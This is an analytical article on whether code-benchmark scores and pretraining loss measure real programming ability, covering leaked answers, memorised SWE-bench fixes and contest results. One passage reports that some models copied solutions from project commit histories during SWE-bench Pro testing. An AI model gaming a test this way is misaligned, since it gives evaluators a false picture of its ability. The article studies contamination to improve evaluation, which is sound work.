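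Cotra and colleagues left an unreleased internal model out of the fit, and they discuss what further data would help interpret the change. The steeper line covers less than a year of releases from one company. The amount of held-out code is also small, which OpenAI acknowledges, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

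A change of tokenizer could distort the trend because loss is measured per token. If a model's total surprisal on a passage is 240 natural-log units, its loss is 1.0 when the tokenizer makes 240 tokens and 0.8 when it makes 300, although the model predicts the passage equally well in both cases. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the graph may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and so usually makes fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. An uncorrected switch would have hidden some improvement around 2024. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

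For the same reason, nobody should rank companies by their raw losses. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Converting to loss per character would correct for this, but the losses still wouldn't be comparable because each company tests on its own code.

The held-out files were OpenAI's own code, and Hindle and colleagues found that each software project has its own names and habits. If later models trained on more of OpenAI's other code, they could have learned its house style without seeing any of the held-out files. That would lower the loss without making the models better at programming elsewhere. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but holding out the test files doesn't rule it out, because similar code could still be in the training data.

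### What a lower average can consist of

A fall in average loss could come from important abilities or trivial ones. Suppose that one token in every 200 is a value that the model must compute, as in the test of `median`. If a model raises its probability for those values from 0.1 to 0.9, its loss falls by 3.2 bits on each one. Averaged over all tokens, the fall is 0.016 bits, or 0.011 in OpenAI's units, which is half a year of progress at the pace before 2026. A model could achieve the same fall by making every token about 1% more probable, for instance through slightly better guesses about names and formatting.

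The average alone cannot distinguish these two improvements. It would help to report separate losses for computed values, calls to unfamiliar functions, new names and punctuation. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) write in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki considers the measure's detachment from practical evaluations one of its difficulties.

Another difficulty on his list is that nobody knows the floor, H(P) in the equation above. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.6, GPT-4's avoidable loss is 0.31, and reaching a loss of 0.76 removes almost half of it. If the floor is 0.3, the same progress removes only a quarter. Some of the floor comes from arbitrary choices, such as whether to call a variable `balance` or `funds`, that no model, however intelligent, could determine from the earlier code.

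### Models with similar loss and different ability

OpenAI's older models are useful to compare because several have nearly the same pretraining loss but very different scores. Anthropic's chief science officer responded to OpenAI's post with an analysis that includes these models. The figures below come from a summary of that analysis on a Japanese news site, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The capability index combines results from many benchmarks.

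| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, although their losses differ by only 0.002. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. o1 and o3 write out long reasoning before they answer, which GPT-4o normally does not do. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

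Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss misses these gains because it measures how well the raw pretrained model compresses text, which does not depend on reinforcement learning. He still calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He objects mainly to using it as a limit on development, because it misses gains from reinforcement learning and a company can shift it through its choice of training methods or test format, as oaoage summarizes.

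The gap between loss and capability can last for years. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet capability scores began rising faster during that period, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning.

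These comparisons weaken the case for loss as a complete measure of intelligence. They also weaken the simplest explanation of inflated scores, that a model scores higher because it has become better at predicting human code. GPT-4o and o3 are about equally good at that, so something else must explain the gap in their index scores. It could be better reasoning, or it could be practice on problems that resemble the benchmarks, since the index is made of benchmark scores and reinforcement learning often uses problems with checkable answers. We can't tell which from pretraining loss.

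### Open models at a fixed loss

An analysis of models with publicly available weights puts a number on progress outside pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, examined 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured how well each base model predicted code, web text and a mixture of other material, all from after the models' training data ended, and adjusted the results for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted

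index score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

where the index is Epoch AI's. The value of c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. If two models predicted text equally well but one came out a year later, the later one would score about seven points higher. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

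In the formula, loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. But release date stands in for everything that changed over those 18 months, including better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and possibly more training on benchmark-like problems. The 52% is therefore not an estimate of how much reasoning improved. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result holds for the leading closed models.

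His comparison of different texts bears more directly on code. Some critics object that OpenAI's graph exaggerates progress because the training of recent models focuses more on code. If so, loss on code should have become a poor guide to loss on other text. Across the 19 models, losses on the three kinds of material correlated strongly, and using code instead of web text hardly changed the result. So a model that predicts code well usually predicts ordinary writing well too. This modestly supports Pachocki's view, since it suggests the skill isn't limited to brackets and library calls. But larger and better-trained models tend to improve at everything together, so the correlation doesn't show that learning to predict code makes a model better at anything else.

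Post-training (everything after pretraining) also adds variation between models released at the same time. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* examined thousands of public models and found that models with the same pretraining budget can have very different capabilities. The best results that developers could reliably get from a given budget stayed stable over time for most tasks, but not for mathematical reasoning.

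High loss doesn't rule out ability either. As an extreme case, both Ivanov and Larsen et al. imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. A programmer could avoid the letter with little trouble. More realistically, a model that strongly prefers one style of code might predict programs in another style badly, even though its own programs work.

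### A 200-token program

Even when the loss is very low, a model may rarely write a particular correct program. Suppose a program has 200 tokens. At 190 of them, mostly punctuation, keywords and repeated names, the model gives the right token a probability of 0.999. The other ten are decisions, such as which comparison to use or what to return, and there the right token gets 0.7. The total surprisal is

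190 × 0.00144 + 10 × 0.515 ≈ 5.42 bits

Dividing by 200 gives an average of 0.027 bits per token, far below any figure in this section. But if the model samples tokens from its probabilities, the chance of producing that exact program is

0.999¹⁹⁰ × 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.83 × 0.028 ≈ 0.023

or about 2%. The two results agree, since 2 to the power of −5.42 is also 0.023. The average looks tiny because it spreads ten uncertain decisions over 190 near-certainties. Those ten tokens make up 5% of the program and carry 95% of its surprisal.

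If the model predicted the 190 easy tokens perfectly, the average would fall only to 0.026 bits and the chance would rise only to 2.8%. If it instead raised the probability of each correct decision from 0.7 to 0.9, the average would fall to 0.009 bits and the chance would rise to 29%.

The method of choosing tokens also matters. A model that always took the likeliest token would write this program every time, because no alternative to a token with a probability of 0.7 can be likelier. But if the correct token at one decision had a probability of 0.4 and a wrong one had 0.6, the same method would never produce the program. One decision that barely affects the average can therefore completely change a benchmark result.

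A benchmark accepts any program that passes its tests, so a model's chance of passing is the total probability it assigns to all passing programs, not the probability of the reference program alone. Suppose six of the ten decisions are choices such as variable names, where any option the model might pick works. Only the other four decisions can then cause a failure, and the chance of passing is about 0.83 × 0.7⁴, or 20%. The loss on the reference program is still 0.027 bits per token.

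If an agent can run the tests and finds and fixes 80% of its errors, each of the four important decisions ends up right with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, and each easy token with probability 0.9998. The chance of passing rises to about 75%.

| What counts as success | Chance | Loss on the reference program |
|---|---|---|
| The exact program, in one attempt | 2.3% | 0.027 bits per token |
| Any passing program, with six interchangeable choices | 20% | 0.027 bits per token |
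| Any passing program, after repairing 80% of errors | 75% | 0.027 bits per token |

Repeated attempts also make an exact copy more likely. If each attempt has a 2.3% chance of producing one, 100 independent attempts have a 91% chance of producing at least one, although something must then pick it out from the rest.

The calculations for passing programs optimistically assume that errors are independent. If a model chooses the wrong algorithm at the start, many later tokens will be wrong for the same reason, and fixing them one at a time won't help. An agent may also miss an error in a case its tests don't cover, such as a customer withdrawing the entire balance.

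The model could have reached the 0.7 for each decision in different ways. It might have worked out what the program needs, seen the same decision in thousands of similar programs, or seen this exact program. All three would give the same surprisal, so telling them apart requires evidence about the training data or a test that changes what the model can rely on.

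## Copied code and leaked benchmark answers

Repetition can raise a coding score most directly when the model's training data contains the answer or a near copy of it. *DéjàVu* (Lopes et al., 2017) measured how often whole files repeat on GitHub. It covered 4.5 million projects in Java, C++, Python and JavaScript, excluding forks, the labeled copies that users make of each other's projects. These projects held more than 400 million files but only 85 million different ones, so roughly four in five files repeated another file in the collection. Gabel and Su excluded matches between duplicate files, so their figures leave out most of this copying.

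### How duplicates distort a test

Researchers often test a model of code by splitting a collection of files at random into a training set and a test set. If the collection contains copies, some files in the test set will also have copies in the training set. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, looked for near-duplicates in ten collections that other researchers had used. The collections' creators had already tried to remove exact copies, but near-duplicates still made up 5% to 69% of the files, depending on the collection.

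Allamanis then measured how much several models gained from test files that had a near-duplicate in the training set.

| Task | Accuracy with shared duplicates | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token in JavaScript | 55.1% | 49.1% |
| The same, counting only names | 17.7% | 8.6% |
| Suggesting names for variables | 55.0% | 34.4% |
| Predicting pieces of quoted text | 43.9% | 25.6% |

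The duplicates helped most with names and quoted text, which a model can rarely predict unless the file was in its training data. Larger versions of the JavaScript model also gained more from the duplicates than smaller ones did. A larger model may therefore outscore a smaller one on a test that includes copies partly because it has memorized more.

Whether the higher figures count as inflated depends on what the tool is for. Programmers who want a copy of existing code will paste it, so an autocomplete tool should be judged on new code. But some tools restore readable names to scrambled programs. These programs often include copies of public libraries, so tests of such tools should include copied code.

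### What deduplication misses

Deduplication means deleting all but one of each group of copies. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near-copies, Allamanis listed the names and literal values in each file and computed the Jaccard similarity of each pair of lists, which is the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If two files have 50 distinct items each and share 45, they have 55 distinct items in total, so their similarity is 45/55, or 0.82. Allamanis treated two files as duplicates if this similarity was above 0.8 and a version that also counts how often each item occurs was above 0.7. In a manual check of 200 flagged pairs, all were real duplicates.

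The method rarely flags a file wrongly, but it can miss many copies. Renaming the variables in a file changes its list of names, although the program still does the same thing. A ten-line benchmark solution inside a thousand-line file hardly affects the comparison. Developers can instead search their training data for the benchmark's own text, but that misses reworded problems and rewritten solutions. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) points out that answers can also leak through synthetic data, which is training material written by other models.

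### HumanEval and MBPP

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two public training collections, the Pile and the Stack, for the reference solutions to HumanEval and MBPP. They compared each solution with every stretch of text of the same length in the training files and scored each comparison from 0 to 100 by how closely the characters matched. They then rescored the 500 best matches with a plagiarism detector designed for students' programs, which compares structure and ignores names, and used the higher of the two scores.

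One MBPP problem, for example, is to check whether all the numbers in a list are different. The reference solution compares the list's length before and after removing repeats. The Stack contains a function called `is_simple` that does the same to a graph. The function scored 79 for its characters but 93 for its structure. In another case, The Stack held a nearly identical solution that a programmer had disabled by turning it into comments, and it scored 91 for its characters and 0 for its structure.

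Riddell and colleagues counted a solution as seen if it scored 100. The pass rates on seen problems below follow from their published totals.

| Benchmark and model | Solutions seen | Pass rate, seen | Pass rate, not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, StarCoderBase-15.5B | 20.8% | 71% | 34% |
| HumanEval, StarCoderBase-15.5B | 18.9% | 65% | 23% |
| HumanEval, CodeGen-NL-16B | 12.2% | 60% | 8% |
| HumanEval, Pythia-12B | 12.2% | 50% | 4% |

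Removing the seen problems lowered StarCoderBase's score by about eight points on each benchmark. The actual overlap may be larger, because the researchers searched only part of the Stack. The Stack's creators had already tried to remove both benchmarks by matching text.

Programs that appear often might be easy to write. Riddell and colleagues checked this with the models trained on the Pile, which contains far fewer of the MBPP solutions than the Stack does. Those models generally did worse on the problems whose solutions were in the Stack than on MBPP as a whole, so StarCoderBase's advantage on those problems probably didn't come from their being easier. The check works less well for HumanEval because the Pile and the Stack contain many of the same solutions.

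A match also doesn't prove that an answer leaked. The programmer who wrote `is_simple` probably didn't have MBPP in mind. Programmers keep solving the same small problems, so their short functions often match, and in such cases contamination is hard to tell apart from ordinary pattern completion. These models were also much weaker than current ones, and the eight points are weak evidence about a model that now scores 95%.

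*On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* introduced a set of new problems instead. The leading models on HumanEval did up to 43% worse on the new set, but it is harder by design, so the drop can't be attributed to leakage alone.

### What SWE-bench requires

SWE-bench tests models on real software projects instead of short exercises. It has 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, and 850 of them come from Django, a toolkit for building websites (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). Each problem starts from an issue, a bug report or request that the project's programmers have since dealt with. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue.

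Hidden tests then grade the result, and the model must pass them all. Some of these tests failed before the original fix and passed after it. Others passed both before and after, and catch changes that break something else. In 2024 OpenAI paid for a cleanup in which three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems. The 500 that were kept became SWE-bench Verified.

The original fixes and the discussions around them are public. Model developers also tend to train on recent copies of popular projects, which already contain the fixes. A model may therefore be asked to repair an old version of a file after training on the repaired version.

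### Finding the faulty file without seeing the code

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only the name of a project and the text of an issue, and asked them to name a file that the real fix had changed. The table shows how often three of the models succeeded.

| Source of the issues | o3 | Claude 4 Opus | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 73% | 63% |
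| Other SWE-bench problems | 69% | 71% | 57% |
| Newer issues from the same 12 projects | 59% | 56% | 43% |
| Seven other popular projects | 55% | 56% | 47% |

Between 21% and 27% of the issues in each group reveal the path. With those issues excluded, o3 scored 70%, 63%, 50% and 47%, so the pattern remains.

Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorized both the particular issues and the 12 projects. The evidence that models memorized the issues is stronger. o3 scored 17 points lower on newer issues from the same projects than on Verified, although general knowledge of those projects should help with both. Part of that gap may have other causes. Verified's reviewers favored clearly described problems, and some newer issues may involve files created after the model's training data ended.

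Six of the ten models did at least as well on issues from the other seven projects, which include NumPy and pandas, as on newer issues from the 12 projects. If models knew the 12 unusually well, they should have done better on them. It seems more likely that models know popular Python projects well in general.

Liang and colleagues also tested verbatim recall. They deleted the functions that the real fix had changed, then asked models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token runs in each answer also appeared in the real code. Claude 4 Opus's share was 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer issues and 13.9% on the other projects. Some overlap is inevitable, but the much higher figure for Verified suggests recall.

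In another test, models saw only the lines just before a faulty passage and had to write what came next. They reproduced at least one passage of the fix exactly in 12% to 32% of the Verified problems. This result is harder to interpret because some fixes are short and obvious, and the test had no comparison with newer issues to show how often a model would get one right by chance.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

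In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to clean up. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites flawed tests and contamination as the reasons.

Experienced engineers audited 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole benchmark. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail missing from the issue. In one problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so an otherwise correct solution that gives the function another name will fail. In another problem, the issue describes one bug but the tests cover three.

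These flaws lower the scores of models that work only from the issue, but they also make memory more useful. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not specify. In its reasoning, the model wrote from memory that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

The top score on the full set of 500 problems is 95%, which means 25 failures, so the model that reached it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed problems. It could have inferred some of the missing details from the project's conventions, but where a required name is arbitrary, memory is the more likely explanation.

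OpenAI tested for contamination directly by using GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a code comment word for word.

GPT-5.2's answer shows why memorizing a fix may not be enough to pass a thorough set of tests. The issue was that Django's login code queried the database even when it had no username. GPT-5.2 reproduced from memory the condition that the real fix had added, and OpenAI describes its answer as the exact fix. But the model put the check too early, before Django looks for the username under other field names. On a site where people log in with an email address, that version could reject everyone, so the model would still have to move the check to pass such tests.

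OpenAI published examples of recall but did not estimate how common it was. Chen, Yang and colleagues (*Schrödinger's Code Repository*, 2026) revealed each issue to several models piece by piece, without any code. Experts checked the replies for details that the models had not been given. Every model showed signs of recall on more than 65% of the Verified problems and recalled parts of the actual fix or the tests on more than 18%. The larger figure includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which someone who knows the project might also be able to do.

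### How much leakage adds to the score

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the leaked problems from SWE-bench Verified. They tested whether a model could complete distinctive snippets from a project, a sign that it had trained on that project. They then checked whether the fix was still in the project's code just before the model's training data ended. If it was, they assumed the model had seen the fix, and they removed the problem. The table gives the best result with each model before and after the removal.

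| Model | Released | All 500 problems | Remaining problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | 63.2% | 53.9% |
| Doubao-Seed | May 2025 | 78.8% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% |

GPT-4 lost 42.5% of its original score, while Doubao-Seed lost 5.2%. Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models generalize better and that the benchmark still tracks real progress.

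A difference in difficulty could produce the same pattern. In most of the problems that remain for recent models, programmers later removed or rewrote the fix, and these problems may involve more complicated code. Weaker models would then lose the most, even if no model had memorized anything. So the drops don't measure leakage exactly. On problems that would take an engineer one to four hours, all of the top ten entries lost at least 20% of their original success rates, but only 21 to 25 such problems remained. If the leading entry had solved two more of them, its success rate would have barely dropped.

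Having seen a problem's fix in training was neither sufficient nor necessary for solving it. The top ten entries all failed on 30 problems whose fixes had probably been in the training data. In 16 of these, the models usually failed because they looked for the bug in the wrong place. The same ten entries all solved 61 problems whose fixes had probably not been in the training data, although the issue text hinted at the solution in 21 of them.

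Some SWE-bench issues contain the whole solution, which an agent can copy without having memorized it or doing much reasoning. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes an earlier study by Aleithan and colleagues, who examined 251 patches from an agent using GPT-4 and found that the issue contained the complete fix in 32.67% of cases.

### Fresh problems and private code

One remedy is to use problems created after a model's training data ends, as some benchmarks do with programming contests. *SWE-rebench* (2025) introduced an automated system that keeps collecting new issues from public projects. When Chen, Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, it solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 SWE-rebench problems created after the model's release. Leakage may explain some of this gap, but the newer problems also come from a different mix of projects and may well be harder.

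Another remedy is to use code that was never public. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) combines private code bought from startups with tasks from public projects. It also uses longer tasks that require changes to several files. The public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

At first, the best models passed only 23.3% of the public tasks, while the best entries on Verified passed close to 80%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that eight months later the best models passed 80.3%. Better models probably account for much of this rise, but published tasks can also leak into later training data. When OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026, it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination than in Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete fix.

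OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict, as in Verified, and others were weak enough to pass an incomplete fix. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole public set, classifies 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable, partly because some tests require exact class names that the task doesn't give.

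Models can also copy answers during the test. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had taken solutions from the projects' commit histories (the records of past changes), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Keeping the answers out of the training data doesn't prevent this, so the test environment has to hide them too.

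### Recalling a fix and knowing a project

Someone who has maintained Django for years will guess that a bug in checking usernames is in `validators.py`. This expertise will also help with the next Django bug, whereas remembering the fix for one old issue helps only with that issue. Neither is much use on a company's private code.

Models seem to find the relevant code in these projects quickly. *RepoMirage* (2026) reports that GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the Verified problems it solved, and no more than three in 88%. GPT-5 may have learned the projects during training, but the issue descriptions may also point to the right file.

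Chen, Yang and colleagues tested this by disguising the projects. They replaced each project's own names and file paths with plausible alternatives, so Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the issues, reordered functions and rewrote some of the code near the bug without changing what it did.

| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
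| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Gemini's score fell the most, possibly because it was tested only on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of leakage. For the other three models, the new names and paths had the largest effect of any single change, and rewording the issues had almost none. The researchers analyzed the extra steps taken by two of the models and found that more than 80% of those steps went into exploring the project. On one Django problem, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix, because its knowledge of where things were no longer applied and it had to find them by reading.

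The disguise might make any project harder to understand. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) found that changing the displayed file paths lowered one small model's accuracy at finding the faulty file from 62% to 42%. A path such as `timezone.py` helps even someone who has never seen the project.

To check for this, Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised the 110 newer problems as well. GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise, which suggests that the losses on Verified came from familiarity. But that is only 19 problems. If the disguise had reduced the model's successes by the same proportion as on Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

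## New problems in familiar languages

A familiar method can solve a completely new problem. Contest programmers therefore collect solution templates, which are pieces of code for standard methods that they can adapt to many problems. One template finds the shortest route through a network, whether the problem describes roads, flights or moves in a puzzle. The common templates appear many times in models' training data. A model may therefore pass a test without a leaked answer by picking the right template and filling in the details, which is closer to pattern completion than to novel problem solving.

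### A standard method and a fresh observation

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with problems from past contests. In one, Substring 2, the program receives two strings of zeros and ones, S and T, and must find the smallest number of digits to change in T so that it appears somewhere in S. Suppose S is 11001 and T is 010. T can line up with 110, 100 or 001, which differ from it in one, two and two places, so the answer is 1. Checking every position this way is easy to program, but the strings can have up to a million digits each, so the program might need 250 billion comparisons.

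If T starts at position i of S, the number of differences is

Σⱼ [S(i+j) · (1 − T(j)) + (1 − S(i+j)) · T(j)]

because the expression in brackets is 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match. Once T is reversed, this sum becomes a pair of convolutions, and a standard algorithm called the fast Fourier transform (FFT) computes them for all positions at once. Serious contestants have FFT code ready to paste. Their main task is to recognize that the problem calls for it.

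Colouring Game starts with a row of red and blue cells. On her turn, Alice paints two neighboring cells white, at least one of which must be red. Bob does the same, but at least one of his cells must be blue. Alice goes first, and the first player who cannot move loses. The program must determine who wins with perfect play on a row of up to 500,000 cells.

The solver first has to notice that a player with more cells of their own color always wins. If the colors are equal in number, only the stretches of alternating red and blue matter. Each move removes two neighbors from a stretch and leaves two shorter stretches, either of which may be empty. A theorem about such games assigns a value to a stretch of n cells:

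g(n) = mex { g(i) ⊕ g(n−2−i) }, for i from 0 to n−2

Here ⊕ is the exclusive-or of two binary numbers, and mex is the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that is missing from the set. In a stretch of four cells, removing a pair at one end leaves a stretch of two, which has value 1, and removing the middle pair leaves two single cells, which have a combined value of 0. The smallest missing number is 2, so g(4) = 2. Alice loses only if the values of all the stretches combine to 0 under ⊕.

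Computing every value up to 500,000 this way is too slow. But a programmer who prints the first few hundred can see that they eventually repeat in a cycle of 34, and can then write the final program in fewer than twenty lines. The programmer can't get this whole chain of steps from a template.

How new an observation is depends on what the solver has read, though. Mathematicians know the game on alternating stretches as Dawson's Kayles and published its 34-step cycle decades ago. A model that recalled the cycle would have less to discover than most contestants.

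### Problems from after the training cutoff

In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) tried to remove leaked answers using each problem's date. They collected 511 problems from the programming contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and recorded when each first appeared. They could then compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Where a developer had not published the cutoff, they used the model's release date.

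The base version of DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter model solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, and its scores stayed low after that. GPT-4o also scored lower on LeetCode problems published after its training cutoff. Codestral scored 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

The simplest explanation for DeepSeek's drop is that its training data included many of the older LeetCode problems. Harder problems in the later months are an unlikely cause, because GPT-4-Turbo and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable drop over the same months, and DeepSeek's scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly steady.

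Jain and colleagues found another sign of narrow training when they compared scores on HumanEval+ and the easy problems in LiveCodeBench. Base models and commercial models scored about the same on both, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why many open models with extra training did much better on HumanEval+. One of them, a small DeepSeek model, scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the LiveCodeBench problems.

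Testing a model on problems published after its training cutoff can rule out leaked answers, but familiar methods may still solve those problems. LiveCodeBench took its AtCoder problems from beginner contests and deliberately left out the harder ones, so good scores after the cutoff don't show how a model would do without a familiar method.

### Knowledge, logic and observation

LiveCodeBench Pro was an attempt to answer that question. Zheng and colleagues gathered 584 problems from Codeforces and leading student contests, capturing each one before solutions appeared online. Medalists from international contests then labeled the problems by what makes them hard. Knowledge-heavy problems, such as Substring 2, are much easier for someone who has the right template. Logic-heavy problems need a long, careful derivation. Observation-heavy problems, such as Colouring Game, depend on an insight,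 and the code is short once the solver has it.

The difficulty of each problem comes from human contestants. On Codeforces, a contestant with rating r solves a problem of difficulty d with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

so someone has an even chance on a problem that matches their own rating and about a 9% chance on one rated 400 points higher. Zheng and colleagues used the same formula to estimate ratings for models. They called problems easy up to 2000, medium up to 3000 and hard above that. The table gives the results for four models without tools and with one attempt per problem.

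| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1442 |
| GPT-4o | 9.9% | 0.0% | 0% | 592 |

None of the twenty models in the study solved any of the hard problems. Most did well on knowledge-heavy and logic-heavy problems and badly on observation-heavy ones. The next table compares how difficult several types of problem are for people, on average, with how well the models did on them.

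| Type of problem | Label | Average difficulty | Model ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment trees, a way of storing data | Knowledge | 2629 | o4-mini-high above grandmaster level |
| Dynamic programming, which builds answers from smaller cases | Logic | 2431 | o4-mini-high above grandmaster level |
| Combinatorics | Logic | 2423 | o4-mini-high above grandmaster level |
| Interactive, where the program must query the judge | Observation | 2152 | o4-mini-high around 1500 |
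| Game theory | Observation | 1900 | Most models below 1500 |
| Greedy, where a simple rule picks each step | Observation | 1708 | Most models below 1500 |
| Ad hoc, with no standard method | Observation | 1578 | Most models below 1500 |

This is roughly what one would expect if familiar templates inflated the scores. People find segment trees hard partly because the code is long and easy to get wrong, whereas a model can write it from memory. Failed submissions also fit this explanation. In a comparison of 125 from o3-mini and 125 from people with similar ratings, the model made 34 more errors in the logic of its algorithms than the people did, but 25 fewer in the logic of its code.

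However, the three types where o4-mini-high did best also have the highest average difficulty, and the rating method alone could produce some of that pattern. If a model solved half of the problems at every level of difficulty, its rating for each type would be close to that type's average difficulty. It would therefore appear much better at segment trees than at ad hoc problems.

Something like this may have happened to a lesser degree. o4-mini-high solved 75% of two-pointers problems, which have an average difficulty rating of 1777, and 37% of segment-tree problems. Zheng and colleagues convert these results into ratings of 1923 for two pointers and 2495 for segment trees, and conclude that the model is stronger at segment trees. By their formula, a person rated 1923 would solve a typical segment-tree problem less than 2% of the time. The model may have learned segment trees unusually well,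 or how hard problems are for people may be a poor guide to how hard they are for the model.

Interactive problems are an exception, since they are fairly hard for people and the model's rating was still low. The labels therefore probably reflect a real weakness in these models, but its size is uncertain. Comparing knowledge-heavy and observation-heavy problems that are equally hard for people would give a better estimate.

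Extra attempts reduced the weakness. The rating of o4-mini at its medium setting rose from 1793 to 2334 when it had ten attempts instead of one, and game theory and greedy problems were among those that improved most. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model can often guess the key fact in such problems, so more attempts give it more chances to guess correctly. Running code also helps, because a model can print the values for Colouring Game and look for the cycle, as a person would, instead of recalling the pattern.

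### Contests in 2026

The 2025 results no longer describe the best models, which now score close to the ceiling on ordinary contest problems. *PerfArena* (2026) tested models on 99 LeetCode problems in seven programming languages, and GPT-6 Astra passed 100% of the easy and medium ones and 99% of the hard ones. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini passed 99% of the easy ones but 73% of the hard ones. In Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 has the top score, 90.52%, and Vals AI has retired the benchmark as saturated. Its problems date from 2023 to 2025, so the newest models may well have trained on them, and the comparison by date no longer works.

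Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists LiveCodeBench Pro ratings of 2887 for that model and 2439 for its predecessor. Under the rating formula, a contestant rated 2887 would have about a 34% chance of solving a problem on the border of the hard tier, compared with 0.6% at o4-mini-high's rating of 2116.

Live contests provide stronger evidence, because the problems are new and the best human programmers attempt them at the same time. In July 2026 an OpenAI system competed against 12 finalists at the AtCoder World Tour Finals. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), it had no internet access and solved all five problems in the algorithm division, scoring 8,300 points. The best human scored 4,300, and no human solved problems C or E. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding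 competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter that division a year earlier.

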